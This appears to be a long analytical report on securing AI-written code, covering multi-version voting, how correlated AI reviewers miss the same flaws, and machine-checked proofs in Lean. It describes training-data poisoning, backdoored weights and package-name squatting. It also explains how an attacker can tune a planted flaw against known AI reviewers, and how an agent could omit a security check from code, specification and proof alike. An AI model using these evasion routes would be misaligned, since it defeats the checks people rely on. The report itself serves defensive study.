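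Programs that fail in different ways are not necessarily independent, because they can share an underlying fault. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on the overall size of a grid and ignoring how its values were arranged. A statistical comparison of failures would have rated these programs as fairly diverse.

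The models in both studies are weaker than the best models available in December 2026. Stronger models should fail less often, and in the contest study they shared fewer failures with other models. But programs written by the same strong model still tended to fail together.

### Planted faults

All of these figures describe accidental mistakes on random inputs, whereas an attacker chooses what a planted fault does and when.

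If one of three certificate checks skips the name comparison for a single host with an eight-letter name, a million random tests have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of including that name, because there are about 209 billion such names. A program that passes a million random tests very probably fails on fewer than three in a million random inputs. This bound is useful if the inputs in service resemble the tests, but an attacker who knows the trigger can supply it every time. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish very low failure rates even for accidental faults, and that experiments cannot show that versions fail independently at those rates.

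Having the three versions vote while the library is in use is a much stronger check here than comparing them during testing. When the impostor presents its certificate for the chosen host, the compromised version accepts it and the other two reject it, so the library drops the connection even though nobody knew the trigger existed.

This protection lasts only as long as the attacker controls just one version. Subverting two versions consistently is also easier than in double-compiling, where the attacker needed two compilers to produce identical files. The two versions can contain completely different backdoors, provided that both return "accept" at the right moment. If all three versions came from the same poisoned weights, the attacker already controls all of them.

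Models from different companies can also share a poisoned source, because much of their training text comes from the same public web. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba et al., 2025) shows that this has already happened with scam sites. In one case in November 2024, a user lost about $2,500 after ChatGPT wrote a trading program that sent the private key of the user's cryptocurrency wallet to a fraudulent service. The criminals had published documentation for the service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers use.

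Chen and colleagues turned the text of known scam pages into 265,114 ordinary-sounding programming requests and gave them to four models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Around 4% of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. All four models produced such a program for 3,150 of the requests, whereas this would have happened for about one request if they had erred independently at that rate.

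That comparison exaggerates the agreement somewhat, since some requests were much more dangerous than others and 1,991 of the 3,150 named a scam site. But all four models also wrote code with a malicious address for the other 1,159. Across the experiment, 2,029 malicious domains appeared in the output of all four, nearly 60% of the average model's total. The training data of these four models ended between October 2023 and August 2024. Seven other models, all released in 2025, still produced malicious code on 13–47% of the hardest requests.

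Models also agree on packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) found that 3.6–5.0% of the packages that five leading models mentioned were invented, and that all five had invented the same 104 names. An attacker can register these names, as with the unclaimed package names in llms.txt files. Somebody published malware under one of the invented names after the study's runs, although only about 1% of the names were registered within six months. If W proposed one of the 104 as a dependency and four other models voted on it, the vote could be unanimous. A registry lookup would show that the package did not exist, but only if nobody had registered the name yet.

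### Where a vote is worth having

The name check suits voting unusually well. It takes a certificate and a host name and returns yes or no, so the voter can compare answers directly, without testing whether two long outputs are equivalent. The check is also short and has no side effects, and a mistake in it has serious consequences. Knight and Leveson expected cost to limit duplication to a project's most critical functions. Agents have lowered that cost, but most of a program still consists of actions, such as writing files, that three versions cannot each carry out.

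Instead of following the majority, the maintainer could have the library connect only if all three versions accept the certificate. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that similarly ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed. Under this rule, an attacker would have to subvert all three versions to let an impostor through. But one faulty or malicious version could block every download, and users who cannot update keep their old vulnerabilities.

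Disagreements are worth recording in either case. If two versions accept a wildcard certificate and the third refuses it, one of them may be compromised, or the specification may not define how to treat wildcards. Ron and colleagues traced some of the failures in their study to such an ambiguity, and suggest using shared faults to find unclear passages. Before a release, the maintainer could run the three versions on real certificates and review only the cases where they differ, which is far less work than reading every line of code.

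Versions written by different agents can agree and still be wrong. If the specification omits a name comparison that the program needs, all three versions may omit it too, so whoever writes the specification can compromise every version at once. The program that counts the versions' votes is another single point of failure, though it can be short enough for a person to read in full.

A malicious version can also do harm without winning the vote. If it runs with the library's permissions, it can copy a user's files or open its own connection while always returning the correct answer. Each version therefore has to run in isolation, with access only to the certificate and the host name.

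## How independent is a second AI reviewer?

Voting among three versions suits few parts of a program, so most projects write each change once and rely on review to catch flaws. The maintainer of the download library could add a second reviewing agent, S, and merge a change only if both R and S approve it. S is useful only to the extent that it catches flaws R misses.

### Two reviewers whose misses overlap

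Suppose R and S each miss a share *m* of flaws. Let X be 1 for a flaw that R misses and 0 for one it catches, and let Y record the same for S. The share that both miss is the average of X times Y, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. Both averages are *m*. The covariance is the correlation between the misses, written φ (phi), multiplied by the two standard deviations, each of which is √(*m*(1 − *m*)). This gives:

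share missed by both = *m*² + φ*m*(1 − *m*)

If φ is 0, the misses are independent. If φ is 1, S misses exactly the flaws that R misses and adds nothing.

If two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws (*m* = 0.2) and their misses are independent, both miss 4% of flaws. If their misses are correlated with φ = 0.39, a value measured on a panel of language models, both miss 0.04 + 0.39 × 0.16, or about 10%. If 20 of the library's 2,000 changes contain a serious flaw, R alone lets four through on average. Adding an independent S would cut that to 0.8, but the correlated S cuts it only to about two, because S catches 80% of all flaws but only about half of those R misses.

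*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the general formula for reviewers who differ in skill. If two reviewers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of flaws, the share both miss is *p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)), where φ is the correlation between their misses. A skilled reviewer with correlated errors can therefore be better than a weak independent one. If reviewer R misses 20% of flaws, adding a reviewer S that misses 10% with φ = 0.39 leaves 6.7% undetected, while adding a fully independent S that misses 40% leaves 8%.

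Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when 15 open-weight models judged whether claims were true. They read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the judgments, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

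### How many reviewers a panel is worth

The same reasoning extends to larger panels. If *n* votes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation φ, their average has variance (σ²/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)φ). An average of *k* independent votes has variance σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number of reviewers, a formula named after the statistician Leslie Kish:

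effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)φ)

As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/φ, and no number of additional reviewers can take it higher.

| Reviewers on the panel | Effective number at φ = 0.20 | Effective number at φ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 3.46 | 2.18 |
| Ceiling | 5.00 | 2.56 |

The value of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families judged pairs of sentences, for example deciding whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgment as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes.

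The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli simulated a panel whose members made the same kinds of errors at the same rates but voted independently. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel. The gap between the two panels was 14.0 points on a second dataset and 7.6 on a third.

Unanimous agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because when all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem. The most closely correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (φ = 0.60), and a panel with one model from each of the seven families was worth only 1.93 independent votes.

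Some of the apparent errors may have been reasonable disagreements with the human majority, but the effective number rose only to 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. A greater limitation is that Kohli tested language inference, not code review, and says the correlation may differ for code review. The models tested are also well behind the best ones available in December 2026.

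The Kish formula describes the reliability of an average vote. It does not give the rate at which every reviewer misses the same flaw, which the maintainer needs to know if a single objection is enough to stop a change. SICA's three judges, which all ran on one model, unanimously approved an unsafe instruction.

### Do more capable models share more errors?

Two studies from 2025 suggest that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

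In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. They also found that mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose. In a separate test, models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If this carries over to code, R will be most lenient towards a writing agent that makes errors similar to its own.

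Later work confirms that models still share errors, but how often they do varies greatly with the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. But in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was unanimously wrong on only four of 198 difficult science questions, excluding two grading mistakes, and on none of 530 mathematics problems.

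The format of the questions may explain part of this variation. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave a group of models the same 79 science questions in two forms. In multiple-choice form, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. When the models had to write their own answers, they all got the same 10 questions wrong. A reviewer looking for an unknown flaw has no list of options to choose from, so multiple-choice tests may make joint failures look rarer than they are in code review.

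It is unclear whether the 2025 trend holds for code. In the programming-contest study by Nogueira and colleagues, stronger models shared fewer failures with other models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a vendor's name is weak evidence of independence and recommends remeasuring the correlation whenever a model changes.

A maintainer can measure φ by having R and S review test changes that contain known flaws. If each reviewer misses 20 of 100 flaws, and 10 of those flaws are the same for both, φ is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.38. The result applies only to flaws like the ones in the test.

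### A second model reading the same code

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of same-model and cross-model review. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts in Korean: ten Python programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude.

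GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 artifacts where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the Python programs alone, Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms. The overall result is therefore weak evidence that mixing models helps with code.

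The mixed pair's misses also overlapped. The two reviewers missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent, which implies a φ of about 0.31. That is close enough to Kohli's figure to make the earlier example plausible, although it comes from a single pair of reviews.

The data have other weaknesses. Song excluded 14 failed cross-model sessions, as well as one run of same-model reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the records. That run was not part of the main comparison, but no raw output survives for the other same-model reviews either. The program that matched findings to planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords. Many of Claude's reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted what Claude found.

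*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer could rewrite the code but not run it.

| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Claude | After review by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex repaired three of Claude's solutions and broke 13. The result depended mainly on the stronger model, and no combination beat Claude working alone. If using different models had mattered most, both mixed pairs should have gained. A reviewer that can only object, such as R, cannot break code this way, but its false objections can still hold up correct changes.

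Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how often an AI reviewer blocked correct programs as well as faulty ones. An OpenAI model reviewed programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5, including 110 faulty programs that had passed the visible tests but failed hidden tests. A single reading blocked 10.7% of the faulty programs, and at least one of eight readings blocked 30.0%. If each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of blocking each faulty program, eight readings would have blocked about 60%. The eight readings also blocked 16.0% of correct programs.

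Pooling 20 readings from three model families raised detection to 48.2%, but it also raised false alarms to 36.0%. A maintainer who let any of these readings block a change would have to investigate objections to more than a third of the correct code.

The comparison between reviewers also depended on what counted as an objection. A stronger model from the writer's own vendor blocked far fewer faulty programs than the OpenAI model did. But when Dong counted every finding, not just blocking ones, the same-vendor model flagged 59.1% of faulty programs and the OpenAI model 34.5%, so a reviewer may notice a flaw and still let the change through. The same-vendor model also flagged more correct code, 34.0% compared with 19.3%.

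### Missing information

Two different models can miss the same flaw because neither has the information to recognise it. In Dong's study, the first three model families missed 57 of the faulty programs in every reading. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of these cases the specification did not settle what the program should do. A gap in the specification can therefore undermine a second review, just as it can undermine the use of separately written versions of a program.

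Reviewers can also lack part of the material. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four AI systems searched company filings for conditions attached to loans. A fuller reading of a sample found 16 filings where all four systems had missed such a condition. None of the 16 misses came from simply overlooking a clause in the text they were given. Similarly, if R and S see only the lines that changed, both will miss a flaw that depends on another file.

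Giving reviewers separate evidence may help more than giving the same evidence to another model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment in which votes across models approved 62.9% of risky proposals when all the models read the same evidence, compared with 22.9% for a check using independent sources.

### How many planted vulnerabilities do AI reviewers find?

In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) tested AI reviewers on 208 vulnerabilities planted in ten real software projects. For each vulnerability, they ran an exploit to confirm that it worked and checked that the project's relevant tests still passed. The table shows how many each system found when the whole vulnerability was in a single pull request.

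| Reviewing system | Model | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42% |
| OpenCodeReview | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61% |
| GitHub Copilot | GPT-5.4 mini | 64% |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% |

Claude Haiku 4.5's detection rate ranged from 56% to 67%, depending on the system around it. Detection was lower when the planted code was mixed with legitimate work. One reviewer described the dangerous changes accurately but took them for a deliberate compromise between security and convenience, and raised no objection.

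The best system missed 21%, close to the 20% in the worked example. *Broken by Default* (2026) found a similar rate for accidental vulnerabilities, with models recognising 70 of 89 cases (79%) when asked to check their own vulnerable code. Stronger models would probably do better in both tests. But even 79% detection leaves a determined attacker a reasonable chance, and the weakest system in the table missed more than half. If two reviewers each missed 58% with φ = 0.39, about 43% would get past both.

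### Human reviewers under load

Human reviewers may be more independent. Kohli estimated that ten people's labels were worth four to six independent votes, compared with 2.2–2.5 for the nine models. The estimate doesn't show how often people and models miss the same flaw. People can also ask what a change is for or refuse to merge it, as the maintainer did with the malicious pull request from AISI's test.

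But human attention is limited. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), studies suggest reviewing no more than 200 lines of code an hour. At that rate, one person would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, to review the million lines added in the Bun rewrite. Large changes and time pressure also make reviewers more likely to miss defects.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as the AI-authored share of its pull requests rose to about 90%. The number of pull requests tripled but the number of reviewers grew by only 50%, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The remaining human reviews also became less substantial, and some were approvals with no written comment.

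Public projects show a similar reliance on AI review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories. About 13,000 had a recorded review. Agents alone reviewed 59% of those, people alone reviewed 10%, and both took part in the rest. Maintainers may have read other pull requests without leaving a comment, so the true share reviewed by people could be higher.

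A reviewer can read a change and still miss what is absent from it. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), 14 developers worked with an AI coding assistant, and only two caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One of the two found them by asking the AI whether there were any others. The sample is small, but a missing host-name comparison is this kind of flaw. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) links the volume of AI-written changes to tired reviewers and shallow or missed reviews.

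If a person skims the code and approves it because R and S did, their approval adds little independent information. Recording it as a third review would overstate the number of checks.

### An attacker who chooses the flaw

The correlation φ is an average over the flaws the researchers tested, but an attacker needs only one flaw and can choose one that both reviewers miss.

Suppose an attacker knows which models R and S use and can try out candidate flaws privately. If 10% of candidates get past both reviewers, the attacker needs ten attempts on average to find one that does. If the reviewers were independent and only 4% got past both, it would take 25. Independence makes the attack harder, but not by much if each attempt takes little effort. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) notes that an attacker can keep refining a submission against a publicly visible review setup, but the reviewer has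 only one chance to catch it.

With three or more reviewers, correlations between pairs don't even determine whether such a flaw exists. Suppose three reviewers each miss 50 of 100 flaws, and every pair misses 25 in common. Every pairwise correlation is then zero. But there may be no flaw that all three miss, or there may be 25:

| Who misses the flaw | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25 | 0 |
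| Exactly one reviewer | 0 | 75, or 25 for each reviewer |
| Exactly two reviewers | 75, or 25 for each pair | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 25 |

An attacker could get none of these flaws past Panel 1 but a quarter of them past Panel 2. Both panels have the same individual miss rates and pairwise correlations, so measuring only those would not reveal the difference.

Chen proved that this problem is general and found evidence of it in practice. All 18 models failed on five of 63 hard programming problems (7.9%), about three times the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the models were writing code, not reviewing it. But 67 models tested on mathematics showed a similar excess, all failing on the same 17 of 330 problems.

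If R and S run on the same poisoned weights, they miss exactly the same flaws in code containing the trigger, regardless of their φ on ordinary flaws.

### Can the defender choose reviewers afterwards?

The defender can make an attacker's preparation less useful by choosing the reviewers after a change arrives and keeping some of them secret. The attacker then has to guess which flaws the reviewers will miss.

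Hiding the second reviewer, S, works less well than choosing the second compiler afterwards in diverse double-compiling. To get past the second compiler, the attacker needs a matching backdoor already in place in it, whereas getting past S takes only a weakness that the reviewers already share. If R misses a flaw, an undisclosed S with the same miss rate *m* misses it with probability *m* + φ(1 − *m*), which is 51% in the worked example, compared with 20% for an independent S. Hiding S therefore gives the defender roughly an even chance of catching a flaw that the attacker has already tested against R.

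Keeping the second reviewer hidden is a real improvement over letting the attacker test against both reviewers, especially if one detection exposes the attacker's account and earlier contributions. But a flaw that has got past several public models is more likely to get past a hidden one too. The choice of strong models is also limited, and if the hidden reviewer posts its objections publicly, the attacker can learn from them.

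The defender can also withhold the author's explanation from the reviewer, so that a persuasive description does not influence the verdict. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, removing such descriptions restored all the relevant detections they had caused reviewers to miss. Sumner's reviewing agents likewise saw each change without the writer's reasoning.

Reviewers still need to know what the code is supposed to do. In Song's study, withholding the original request made almost no difference to GPT-5.4's score, but Dong's results suggest that reviewers miss many faults when the specification is unclear. The maintainer could give R and S a specification written by someone other than W and leave out W's explanation of why the change meets it.

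The auditing agent A is well suited to be the undisclosed reviewer, because the company can choose it after the library's release and never tell the maintainer which model A uses. If A catches the missing name comparison, the company can refuse the package. But other users may already have installed it, and changing A's model will not help if every available model misses the flaw.

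## What can be verified without trusting the agent that produced it?

The company can demand evidence that a checker accepts or rejects by a fixed procedure, instead of relying on the verdict of the auditing agent A. Checking such evidence is often far easier than producing it. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute without trusting the person who filled it in. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, applies the same reasoning to proofs about software. If a model writes nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the agent has to try again.

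Programs are harder to check than completed sudokus because no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever accept an impostor's certificate. So a checker has to sample the program's behaviour, reject some safe programs, or require the producer to supply a proof.

### Testing what the library must refuse

A library that ignores certificates altogether, like the code that Roesner and Kohno's contaminated agents wrote, still passes tests that download from an honest server. A useful test needs a server that the library should refuse.

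To set up the test, the company creates its own certificate authority, adds it to the stored list on the test machine, and signs a certificate for wrong.example.org. The test then makes the library try to download from downloads.example.org, and the test server presents that certificate. If the company forgot to add its authority to the list, the test would pass even for a library that doesn't compare names, because the library would refuse to connect to a server whose certificate came from an unlisted authority.

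| The test server presents | Correct library | Library that ignores certificates | Library with no name comparison | Library that skips it for one host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A valid certificate with the right name | connects | connects | connects | connects |
| A valid certificate with the wrong name | refuses | connects | connects | refuses, unless the test uses that host |
| An expired certificate | refuses | connects | refuses | refuses |
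| A certificate from an unknown authority | refuses | connects | refuses | refuses |

Any of the last three tests detects the library that ignores certificates, but only the wrong-name test detects the missing comparison. Each test takes seconds and needs no cooperation from the writing agent W.

Someone still has to think of what to check. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and waits for it to crash, but a library that accepts an impostor keeps running.

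### Reading code without running it

A static analyser examines code without running it. The simplest kind searches for known dangerous patterns, such as `verify=False`, which turns off certificate checks in a popular Python library. This kind can't detect a comparison that W left out, because missing code has no pattern to match.

A more thorough analyser follows every route through the program and reports any that delivers data without the name comparison. It would flag the version that skips the comparison for one host, even if nobody knew which host, because the exception creates such a route. But it would accept a faulty comparison, such as one that treats any two names with the same ending as equal.

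An analyser that never misses a forbidden route must also reject some safe programs. Programmers have long complained about these false alarms, but the alarms matter less when an agent writes the code, because the agent can keep rewriting it until the analyser accepts it.

### Evidence about one executable

An analyser that reads source code cannot detect what a subverted compiler adds later. In translation validation, which Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed in 1998, a validator tries to prove after each compilation that the executable behaves as the source requires. If the compiler made the executable skip the name comparison for one host, no valid proof would exist. Unlike diverse double-compiling, the method needs no second compiler, but the validator may fail to find a proof for a correct executable if the compiler has optimised it heavily.

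Agents can supply such proofs for their own rewrites. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents searched for a faster version of a program and a proof that it was equivalent to the original. They succeeded with some quite deep changes, such as reordering a computation or removing intermediate data. An equivalent program keeps the original's faults, so if the original library had no name comparison, the faster one would also lack it.

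In proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997, the recipient publishes a safety rule and the producer delivers an executable with a proof that it obeys the rule. The recipient's checker tests the proof against the file that will run. If an attacker alters the file in transit, either the proof no longer fits or the altered file still obeys the rule. With a suitable rule, the attacker who put altered copies of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's cache would have had to prove they were safe. The early systems enforced simple rules, such as staying within a permitted area of memory, because tools could prove those automatically.

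### The certificate rule as a specification

A machine-checked proof can cover any property that somebody can write in the language of a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. The rule for the download library might look like this in plain words:

```
for every host name h, certificate chain c, time t and opening exchange x:
    if the library delivers data from the connection, then
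        c leads back to an authority on the stored list, and
        t falls within the dates of every certificate in c, and
        the server's certificate in c contains a name that matches h, and
        x contains a valid signature by that certificate's key
```

A proof must cover every host name, so W could not complete it if the code had a backdoor for even one name. Random tests would almost certainly miss such a backdoor.

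The rule also shows how easily a specification can be incomplete. A library that refuses every connection obeys it, so the company needs a second rule requiring the library to connect when all four conditions hold. "Matches" needs a definition too, since a certificate for `*.example.org` should cover downloads.example.org but not example.com. The proof would also assume that nobody can forge signatures, which depends on the cryptography rather than the library.

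### How a kernel checks a proof

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A person or an agent usually writes a Lean proof as a series of short commands, such as "split this into two cases". Lean's elaborator expands the commands into a proof term, which spells out every step. The kernel, a much smaller program, then uses a fixed set of rules to check whether the term proves the stated theorem.

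Under one of the kernel's rules, if *f* proves "A implies B" and *a* proves A, then applying *f* to *a* proves B. If *a* proves something else, the kernel rejects the whole term. This check doesn't depend on how *f* or *a* was found, so it works the same way however clever or faulty the elaborator is. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, calls the elaborator untrusted by design in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

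A proof file can also contain programs that run while Lean processes it. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about mathematics in Lean, describes putting a 13-million-line proof by Anthropic's models in a sandbox before compiling it, because AI-written code could in theory delete the user's files. A malicious program running beside the kernel could also interfere with the kernel. A careful recipient therefore exports the proof term to a file that contains no executable code and checks it with a separate program.

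### Bugs in the kernels

A kernel is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The kernel had failed to check part of one complicated kind of definition. According to de Moura, Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

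Lean users guarded against this danger by checking important proofs with a second, independently written kernel. But Kumar's proof also got past a week-old copy of nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had a different bug, and the proof exploited both. The latest version of nanoda would have caught the proof, because Bailey's project had fixed that bug the week before. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report.

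A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its author had copied this part of the official kernel's design. The number of kernels therefore overstates how many independent checks they provide, as with the agent-written programs that shared a mistake involving circles.

AI models found several of that summer's bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with finding one that a malicious program could exploit if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a security model to find more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of those. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that very few such bugs had turned up in earlier years, and that he has not yet seen an agent exploit one without being asked.

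Breitner responded by having Claude write a kernel called con-leche, with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof. The official kernel is still a root of trust, but it now has to be right about only that one proof instead of every proof con-leche checks.

A bug in Lean's compiler could still introduce errors into con-leche's executable. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two use different compilers, so a bug is unlikely to affect both in the same way. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) reports that Lean now comes with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean in addition to its own kernel. Con-leche can check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds.

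### Seventeen million lines in a day

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, written with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it the next day, although one person would need about 40 years of full-time work to read it at the recommended review speed of 200 lines an hour.

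The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) bases the certification on four points:

1. The statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where specialists in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it, and all got the same exported proof file.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Two separate tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's files with Mathlib's version.
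4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted the exported file, which contained no code that could run.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes a proof with 175,187 modules that assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda, an external checker for Lean proofs, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

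The separate kernels were worth having because Sutherland compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, which had a bug that could make a false proof look checked. The security company Trail of Bits had found the bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying blue checkmarks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's theorem. The bug was in a function outside the kernel that cuts up strings of text, and nanoda, which is written in Rust, does not use Lean's version of that function.

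Claude helped both to write the proof and to check it. It wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code. If his report had been the only evidence, readers would have had to trust an agent's account of its own developer's result. But other people repeated the work on their own machines, and human programmers wrote some of the kernels.

People still had to read the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that state Alpöge's results. The line for the Riemann hypothesis came from Mathlib, so the producer of the proof did not write it. Three more lines, about a wider family of functions, were new in the release and needed closer reading. In two of them, changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" would have included known counterexamples.

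### What agents can prove about software

Proofs about software used to be rare because trained experts had to write them by hand. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reports the largest attempt so far to change that. Anthropic (2026) and the company Theorem had Claude prove properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in the Rocq proof assistant, with roughly 600,000 lines for an executable of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

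The researchers got their specifications by converting the libraries' existing fuzz tests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points to the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They show that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. That is a strong guarantee against a large class of attacks, but a download library with no name comparison could still satisfy it.

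Other projects prove more about what a program does. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes teams of Claude Code agents verifying xv6, a small teaching operating system, with 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The agents also wrote specifications for individual functions. If two specifications conflicted, the proof of the main theorem failed, so people did not have to review each specification.

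The *Vero* (2026) benchmark tests agents on writing both the code and the proofs for 43 multi-module projects. The best configuration in August 2026 fully solved 27, and ten were not solved by any configuration. Agents struggled more with organising a whole project than with proving individual facts. Specialised proving systems seem to matter less than before, since *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) got better results from general agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

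These results suggest that current agents could write a proof for the library's certificate check, a short function with no side effects, though nobody in these studies tried this.

### When the specification is wrong

A kernel cannot check whether a theorem means what its readers think it means. Xena gives a Lean definition that looks like Fermat's last theorem and compiles, but is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this false statement, but the opposite error makes a statement weaker than intended and therefore too easy to prove.

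In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a flawed formal version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero. Karazoupis replaced the conjecture's exact equality with a subtraction of this kind, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the statement for 20, since 6 − 20 = 0, and for every other even number from 6 up. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement was true.

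An attacker who controls W could do the same to the certificate rule. If W writes the code, the specification and the proof, it can leave the name comparison out of all three, and every kernel will accept the result. This could also happen by accident, because whatever caused W to omit the comparison from the code may also cause it to omit it from the specification. The proof helps the company only if somebody else writes or reads the specification.

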